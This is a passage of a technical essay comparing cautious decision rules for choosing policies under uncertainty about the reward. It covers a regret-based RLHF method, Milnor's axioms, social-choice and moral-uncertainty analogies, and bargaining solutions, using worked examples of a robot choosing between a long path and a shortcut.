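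The practical algorithm samples 16 responses per prompt instead of listing them all, and adds a bonus to their rewards before GRPO compares them. The bonus goes mainly to high-scoring responses that the model is unlikely to give. One version gives the entire bonus to a single response. Another spreads it across the group and lets the budget grow as the model moves away from its starting point.

In the main experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters was trained using a reward model that agreed with a held-out reward model on 85.7 per cent of pairs. The table shows each method's highest held-out reward, measured as an improvement on the starting model and averaged over five runs. PPO is an older training method that uses a second network to estimate expected rewards.

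| Method | Peak held-out reward |
|---|---|
| Regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret, bonus for one response | 1.17 |
| Mean of five reward models minus their variance | 1.00 |
| Mean of five reward models | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The five reward models in the ensembles had different architectures and differently calibrated scores, so Wang and colleagues standardized each model's scores before combining them. Standardizing sets one offset and one scale per model but does not remove the separate constants for each prompt.

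The regret method's advantage depended on the quality of the reward model. When the reward model agreed with the held-out model on 95.2 per cent of pairs, most of the methods had similar results.

### What explains the improvement

Human comparisons do not determine the constant C(x) in each prompt's scores, but this constant can't explain why regret beat worst-case value. The plausible rewards all surround one reward model, so adding C(x) to all of a prompt's scores shifts these rewards equally. This raises every policy's worst-case value by C(x) and leaves every regret unchanged, so the policy selected under each rule stays the same. GRPO also removes the constant, since it subtracts each group's average score.

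Regret removes differences in overall level between the rewards in the set, which worst-case value leaves in place. But removing those differences from worst-case value doesn't make it equivalent to regret. In the example with four responses, we can shift every plausible set of scores to have the same average, and the value rule still splits its probability equally between the top two. Regret behaves differently because it compares the model with the best response under each set of scores.

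Wang and colleagues offer two theoretical arguments for that comparison. They prove that if the true reward puts the responses in the same order as the learned scores, the regret rule does at least as well as the value rule at the same budget. The value rule spreads probability evenly over its favoured responses, while the regret rule gives more to the higher-scoring ones. However, if the order is right, always giving the top-scoring response does better still, so the theorem compares two forms of protection against reward error in a case where neither is needed. The value rule can do better when the order is wrong. If the top-scoring response is really worth 2 and the next one 3, which the budget of 2 allows, the expected reward is 2.5 under the value rule, 2.25 under the regret rule and 2 from always giving the top-scoring response.

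Their other argument concerns how well the reward model's training data cover each response. Let μ(y) be the share of response y in the data, ε the average size of the reward model's error over those data, and π* the best policy. For a single prompt, the shortfall from π* is at most

- 2ε maxᵧ π*(y)/μ(y) for the value rule, and
- 2ε maxᵧ |β(y) − π*(y)|/μ(y) for the regret rule, where β is whichever policy makes this largest among those that are best under some plausible reward.

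The regret bound is tighter when the plausible best policies are similar, because most of the difference between them cancels, but it can be far looser when they differ. Suppose π* always gives a response that makes up half the data, and a rival that might be best always gives one that makes up 0.1 per cent of it. The bounds are then 4ε and 2,000ε. Wang and colleagues limit the problem by considering only policies close to the starting model.

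The experiment also changed more than the objective. Regret with the bonus given to one response peaked at 1.17, compared with 0.79 for worst-case value, but still below PPO and GRPO. Only the version with a shared bonus and a growing budget beat them, and worst-case value ran with a fixed budget. Wang and colleagues searched for these settings using the held-out reward model to judge the results. The results favour regret over worst-case value in this set-up, but they don't show how much of the lead over GRPO comes from regret.

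Reward scale matters again once there is a budget, because δ is in the same units as the scores. If we multiply the four scores by 10 and keep the budget at 2, the regret rule always picks the top response. If we instead divide the original scores by 10, it picks the four responses with probabilities of roughly 34, 29, 19 and 19 per cent. GRPO alone would treat all three versions of the scores the same way, because it divides by the spread of scores in each group.

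Wang and colleagues suggest estimating an initial budget by summing the absolute differences between the two reward models' scores on a small sample. Unless someone aligns the models first, an arbitrary constant can affect that estimate. If the two models agreed exactly on 16 responses, adding 1 to every held-out score would raise the estimated error from 0 to 16 without changing any preference. For the version that reached 1.43, they set the budget to 10 times the model's estimated divergence from its starting point, and the factor of 10 is also in reward units.

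## What any rule must assume to compare hypotheses

Maximin depends on the constant offset in each hypothesis's rewards, and minimax regret depends on which options are available. In the early 1950s, decision theorists proved that any cautious rule that meets a few mild conditions has at least one of these weaknesses.

In choice under ignorance, the possible states of the world have no probabilities. Reward hypotheses can stand in for the states, and policies for the options.

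### Milnor's conditions

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares rules by listing conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy. The list below follows Maskin's restatement, but replaces options with policies and states with hypotheses.

- Ordering: the rule ranks all the policies on a menu, with ties allowed.
- Menus: adding a policy doesn't change how the rule ranks the others.
- Symmetry: the names of the policies and hypotheses make no difference.
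- Dominance: a policy with a higher return under every hypothesis ranks higher.
- Continuity: if a policy remains a best choice as the returns approach certain limits, it is still a best choice at those limits.
- Convexity: if two policies are both best choices, so is tossing a coin between them.
- Duplicates: listing the same hypothesis twice makes no difference.
- Offsets: adding a constant to every return under one hypothesis makes no difference. (This is Milnor's "column linearity".)

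Maximin fails only the condition on offsets, minimax regret only the one on menus, and the average with equal weights only the one on duplicates. Milnor also proved that maximin is the only rule that satisfies all the conditions except the one on offsets. Minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies the full list if the menu condition covers only new policies that are not strictly best under any hypothesis.

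*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) shows that the condition on duplicates, combined with ordering, menus, symmetry and a form of dominance, forces a rule to ignore everything except each policy's highest and lowest return. Suppose one policy has returns of 0, 0 and 9 under three hypotheses, and another has 9, 9 and 0. Each policy has the same return under the first two hypotheses, so we can merge them. That leaves (0, 9) and (9, 0), which tie by symmetry. Reordering the second policy's returns to (0, 9, 9) doesn't affect the tie. By dominance, a policy with returns of 0, 5 and 9 is at least as good as (0, 0, 9) and no better than (0, 9, 9), so it ties with both.

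A robot that follows these conditions is therefore indifferent between (0, 0, 9) and (0, 9, 9), although the second policy scores 9 higher under one hypothesis and the same under the other two. If we strengthen dominance so that the robot must prefer the second policy, the conditions contradict each other.

Convexity makes the rule pessimistic. Without it, but with the requirement that a common scale and offset make no difference, the conditions allow any rule that gives a weight of α to the highest return and 1 − α to the lowest, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. In the original table, the shortcut's returns are 9 and −10 and the long path's are both 6, so the shortcut wins if α is above 16/19, or about 84 per cent. Two policies with returns of (0, 0, 9) and (0, 9, 0) both score 9α, but a coin toss between them has returns of (0, 4.5, 4.5) and scores 4.5α. Convexity requires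 the coin toss to score at least as much as the two policies do, so α must be zero, which is maximin.

### Why a rule can't ignore both offsets and menus

Milnor proved that the equal-weight average is the only rule that satisfies the menu and offset conditions along with ordering, symmetry and dominance.

The original table shows why. The long path has returns of (6, 6) and the shortcut has (9, −10), which average −0.5. The menu condition allows us to add an imaginary policy worth −0.5 under both hypotheses. Adding 0.5 to every return under "harmless" and 10 to every return under "harmful" gives the shortcut returns of (9.5, 0) and the imaginary policy (0, 9.5). Swapping the names of the hypotheses turns each of these two policies into the other, so they tie. Since offsets make no difference, they also tied before. The long path beats the imaginary policy under both hypotheses, so it must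 beat the shortcut.

The same argument works for any two policies. With more hypotheses, we can set a policy's returns, one at a time, to its average return, compensating for each change by adjusting its return under another hypothesis.

An average isn't cautious, because it treats a loss of 10 the same under every hypothesis, whether or not the policy was already doing badly there. Under these conditions, a robot that gives special attention to the worst case must therefore let its choice depend on arbitrary offsets or on options it will never take.

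Dropping symmetry would allow unequal weights, such as posterior probabilities, and a designer could give "harmful" extra weight. But a continuous rule would still rank policies by a weighted average, with the same weights whichever hypothesis is worst for a policy. Probabilities do solve the problem with duplicates. If a list contains six copies of "harmless" and one of "harmful", the equal-weight average is 6.3 for the shortcut and 6 for the long path. Splitting the probability of "harmless" among its copies removes the effect of the duplicates.

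Maskin reaches the same average by replacing the offset condition with a requirement that adding a hypothesis under which all policies are equally good makes no difference. He also strengthens dominance, so that a policy ranks higher if it is no worse under any hypothesis and better under at least one. He keeps the conditions on ordering, menus, symmetry, continuity and indifference to a common scale and offset. A designer who would accept an arbitrary offset but wants the robot to ignore irrelevant hypotheses must therefore give up another condition on this list to avoid the average.

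### Is it a mistake to depend on the menu?

Chernoff's objection to regret still has supporters. *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* calls minimax regret a "non-starter" because it depends on the menu of available options.

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, replies that Chernoff offered only an intuition. In Manski's view, a decision maker faces one menu, and good advice concerns that menu, so what the person would have chosen from a different one is irrelevant. When there are no probabilities, he thinks the only advice everyone should accept is to avoid an option if another never does worse and sometimes does better.

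He makes a similar case against requiring choices to be transitive. A farmer has three fields and doesn't know whether conditions will favour corn or soy. Corn earns 2 per field if conditions favour it and loses 1 otherwise, soy does the reverse, and an empty field earns nothing. The farmer can plant corn or soy in the first field, soy or nothing in the second, and corn or nothing in the third. Planting corn, then soy, then nothing earns 1 whatever happens, even though the choices are circular, with corn picked over soy, soy over nothing and nothing over corn. The only other plan that guarantees a profit is soy, then nothing, then corn, which is also circular. Both maximin and minimax regret select these two plans.

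Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats dependence on the menu as evidence that a person perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without definite probabilities. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, tries to repair minimax regret by iterating it. The iterated rule satisfies eight properties that no common rule satisfies together, but only in decision problems that meet certain conditions. Nordbrock gives counterexamples to show that these conditions are necessary.

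Manski's reply is more convincing for a farmer than for a robot. The farm determines the farmer's menu, whereas a robot's menu also depends on which policies its planner happens to consider. Two engineers could give identical robots different menus on the same map, and choosing by regret could then lead one robot to take the long path and the other to take the shortcut.

### Symmetry and overlapping payoffs

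The conditions on offsets and menus have attracted most of the argument, but symmetry is the one that compares hypotheses with each other. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show how much depends on it with two options, A and B:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 10 |

Maximin picks B, since 1 is more than 0. If state 1 can only yield 0 or 1, and state 2 can only yield 10, 20 or 25, then maximin's choice depends only on state 1. A rule that goes only by the payoff in state 2 picks A, and it also satisfies every condition that Milnor used to single out maximin.

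This is possible because symmetry applies only to payoffs that could occur in both states. If either state could yield any of the five payoffs, symmetry would require an option worth 10 in state 1 and 25 in state 2 to tie with one worth 25 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. Ranking options only by their payoff in state 2 would put the first option ahead, violating symmetry.

Puppe and Schlag prove that maximin is again the only rule if the payoff ranges overlap, meaning that the best payoff possible in each state is strictly better than the worst possible in any other. They also assume that the ranking stays the same if every option is combined with the same chance of a fixed payoff. This lets them shrink all the payoffs into the range that the states share, where symmetry applies. If the ranges only touch, maximin may not be the only rule. For example, if state 1 can yield 0 or 1 and state 2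 can yield 1 or 20, their conditions allow either ranking of an option worth (0, 20) and one worth (1, 1).

Minimax regret also needs the overlap, because it calculates regrets within each state but then compares them across states. In the table, A's largest regret is 1 and B's is 10, so minimax regret picks A. If B were worth 19.5 in state 2, its largest regret would be 0.5 and the rule would pick B. That choice assumes that a loss of 1 in state 1 is worse than a loss of 0.5 in state 2. Without overlapping payoffs, the conditions don't support that assumption, and a rule can again satisfy them while ignoring one of the states.

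The robot's original table has returns from 0 to 9 under "harmless" and from −10 to 6 under "harmful", so the ranges overlap. Adding 20 to every "harmful" return shifts that range to 10 to 26, which no longer overlaps with the "harmless" range. If no other returns are possible, Milnor's conditions then no longer single out maximin, and they don't support maximin's switch to the shortcut.

However, a designer can't use overlap as a test, because it depends on an arbitrary offset. Puppe and Schlag assume a single set of preferences over everything that could happen in any state. For instance, a firm can compare its profits in a recession with its profits in a boom. Each reward hypothesis is a different set of preferences, and none determines whether a return of 6 under "harmless" is better than a return of 0 under "harmful". Symmetry nevertheless treats returns of (6, 0) and (0, 6) as equally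 good.

### Hypotheses as people

Economists had already faced this problem when ranking social policies that people disagree about. Maskin proves some of his results by treating each state as a person. Here each hypothesis is a state, so a policy's return under a hypothesis becomes that person's welfare. Amartya Sen, Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts worked out in the 1970s and 1980 which comparisons between people each rule requires.

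Maximin requires only comparable levels, meaning that we can tell whether one person is worse off than another. Applying the same increasing function to everyone's welfare, such as cubing it, doesn't change who is worst off under any policy, so the maximin ranking stays the same. Comparing units means deciding whether one person gains more than another loses. A sum of welfare requires comparable units but not comparable levels, because adding a constant to one person's welfare changes every policy's total by the same amount. Offsets don't affect rankings by expected return for the same reason. The result about averages above is the same theorem with states in place of people. Minimax regret also requires comparable units, because it compares the sizes of losses.

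If both levels and units are comparable, more rules become available. Roberts showed that these rules add to the average a term that depends on how far each person's utility is from the average and doubles when those distances double. The mean minus two standard deviations is one such rule, but the mean minus the variance isn't. Doubling every return quadruples the variance, so the amount of caution would depend on the choice of common unit.

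Comparable levels also allow lexicographic maximin, which compares two policies by their lowest returns, then by their second-lowest returns if those tie, and so on. Maskin adapts a theorem by d'Aspremont and Gevers to show that only this rule and its optimistic opposite satisfy a set of conditions, one of which is that the rule ignores hypotheses on which all policies tie.

Suppose a policy beats the reference under every hypothesis except one that treats all policies alike. With relative return, lexicographic maximin prefers that policy to the reference, while ordinary maximin ties them. However, tiny differences can decide lexicographic maximin's choice. It ranks (0, 9) above (0, 1), but changing (0, 1) to (0.01, 1) reverses the ranking. It is also as sensitive to separate offsets as ordinary maximin.

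If neither levels nor units can be compared across hypotheses, very few rules remain. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule based only on people's rankings must follow one person's preferences if it satisfies a few basic conditions. Sen showed that this is still true when the rule also uses how strongly each person prefers one option to another, if those strengths can't be compared between people. For continuous rules, this follows from the weighted average above. Rescaling one hypothesis has the same effect as changing its weight, so the ranking stays the same under every rescaling only if a single hypothesis has all the weight. A robot using such a rule would act as if it were certain of its reward.

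### Giving moral theories an equal say

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. The theories may measure the value of actions in different units, so a weighted average of those values is meaningless until we set a common scale.

In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same gap between its best and worst available options, as scoring policies from 0 to 1 does. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argued in 2020 for giving every theory the same variance across options instead. They intend this for theories with no common unit. They then choose the option with the highest average value, weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true.

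Variance has the advantage of using every option's score. Suppose there are 100 options. One theory scores the best option 1, the worst 0 and the other 98 options 0.5, while another theory scores half the options 1 and half 0. Both have a range of 1, but their standard deviations are about 0.07 and 0.5. With equal ranges, the second theory would determine most choices. Equalizing the variance instead makes the first theory's differences about seven times as large, relative to the second's, as they are with equal ranges.

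There is also a precise sense in which this gives two equally likely theories an equal say. If σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations across options, a₁ and a₂ are their scales and ρ is the correlation between them, the combined score's correlations with the two theories differ by an amount proportional to

(1 − ρ)(a₁σ₁ − a₂σ₂).

Unless the theories agree perfectly, this is zero only when a₁σ₁ = a₂σ₂, so that both have the same standard deviation after scaling.

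Reward hypotheses can be scaled in the same way. If each of the three policies in the original table counts equally, the standard deviation of the returns is 3.7 under "harmless" and 6.6 under "harmful". If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the average standardized returns are −0.57 for staying put, 0.69 for the long path and −0.12 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the long path. It switches to the shortcut when the probability of "harmless" passes 75 per cent. If the original numbers were already in a common unit, it would switch at 84 per cent.

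The main drawback of giving each hypothesis equal influence is that it removes differences in how much is at stake. Suppose crossing harmful terrain were worth −1,000 instead of −10. With a common unit, the robot would take the shortcut only if it were more than 99.7 per cent sure that the terrain was harmless. With equal variance, the threshold falls slightly, from 75 to 73 per cent, because the larger loss also raises the standard deviation. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord could reply that the method is meant for cases where no common unit exists, but the size of the loss matters to a designer who is unsure whether harm would be mild or disastrous.

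The method also needs a distribution over options. Using only the current menu brings back the problem with regret. Adding the option to drive in circles, worth 0 or −1,000, lowers the threshold from 75 to about 5 per cent. Using all conceivable options avoids this but requires deciding how much weight each one gets. Standardizing over a reference policy's steps, as in the work on correlated proxies, sets the weights by how often that policy encounters each situation.

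It isn't obvious that reward hypotheses should have equal influence. Fairness is a reason to count people equally, since they all have to live with the result, but at most one reward hypothesis is right, and ignoring the others isn't unfair to them. The better argument for equal variance is that every average uses some set of scales, and this set at least doesn't depend on how an engineer happened to write the rewards.

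### Treating the choice as a bargain

Theories of bargaining need neither comparable levels nor comparable units. In 1950, John Nash considered two people who can agree on any of several outcomes and who get a known fallback if they don't agree. He showed that only one solution meets four conditions: it must be efficient, treat identical positions identically, not depend on the offset or scale of either person's utility, and not change when unchosen outcomes are removed. This solution maximises the product of the two people's gains over the fallback.

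For a robot, the reference policy π₀ can serve as the fallback. Among the policies that do at least as well as π₀ under every hypothesis, the robot then maximises

Πᵢ [Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π₀)].

Adding a constant to a hypothesis's rewards doesn't change the product, because the constant cancels inside the brackets. Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant multiplies every policy's product by the same number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Raising each factor to the power pᵢ weights the hypotheses by their posterior probabilities.

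Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. They measured each person's gain as a share of the most that person could gain without leaving anyone worse off than the fallback, and chose the efficient outcome that makes these shares equal. When no such outcome exists, a natural version of the solution maximises the lowest share.

An earlier example had two policies with relative returns of (5, 1) and (2, 3). Maximin picks the second policy, but switches to the first if the second hypothesis is multiplied by 10. Nash's rule picks the second policy at either scale, since the products of the returns are 5 and 6 before the change and 50 and 60 after it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also picks the second policy at either scale, since the policies' lowest shares of the possible gain remain 0.33 and 0.40.

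The two rules respond differently when the set of available policies changes. A third policy with relative returns of (8, 0) has a product of zero, so it doesn't affect the Nash rule's choice. But it raises the largest possible gain under the first hypothesis from 5 to 8. The lowest shares are then 0.33 for (5, 1) and 0.25 for (2, 3), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule switches to (5, 1).

Under both rules, a single hypothesis can rule out a path. In the original table, with staying put as the fallback, both rules reject the shortcut because it is worse than staying put if the terrain is harmful, as a cautious designer would want. But adding a third hypothesis, that the designer wanted the robot to stay still, rules out the long path too, so the robot never moves. With 2,000 sampled reward functions, one strange sample could keep the robot from ever improving on the fallback.

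Rules that don't depend on scale also leave out how much is at stake above the fallback. Under Nash's rule, doubling a gain counts the same whether the gain is two seconds saved or a thousand lives saved, provided that the hypotheses are equally likely.

### How the rules compare

*An axiomatic treatment of three qualitative decision criteria* examines the competitive ratio alongside maximin and minimax regret. The ratio is the best available return divided by the chosen policy's return, and computer scientists use it to judge algorithms that must act before they have seen all their input. Rescaling a hypothesis leaves the ratio unchanged, but adding a constant to its returns changes it. For example, a return of 6 when 9 was possible gives a ratio of 1.5, and adding 100 to both returns reduces it to 1.03.

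The table shows whether each rule withstands a separate offset for each hypothesis, a separate scale for each hypothesis, and new options on the menu. "Yes" means the change never affects how the rule ranks the existing policies. The last column lists what a designer must supply besides the returns.

| Rule | Offsets | Scales | New options | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Yes | No | Yes | Probabilities |
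| Maximin | No | No | Yes | Nothing |
| CVaR | No | No | Yes | Probabilities |
| Maximin on relative return | Yes | No | Yes | Reference policy |
| Maximin on standardized return | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reference policy |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No | No | Nothing |
| Regret divided by range | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Competitive ratio | No | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Average with equal variance across the menu | Yes | Yes | No | Probabilities |
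| Nash product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reference policy |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | No | Reference policy |

Two rules have a "yes" in all three columns. This is consistent with the theorem about averages, which covers rules that use only the returns of the policies on the menu, because these two also use a reference policy. Changing that policy can change the ranking. If the reference policy's return in the bargaining example had been 5 lower under the second hypothesis, the gains would have been (5, 6) and (2, 8), and Nash's rule would have picked the first policy instead of the second. A designer can at least watch what a reference policy does and judge whether it is a sensible fallback, which isn't possible with an offset.
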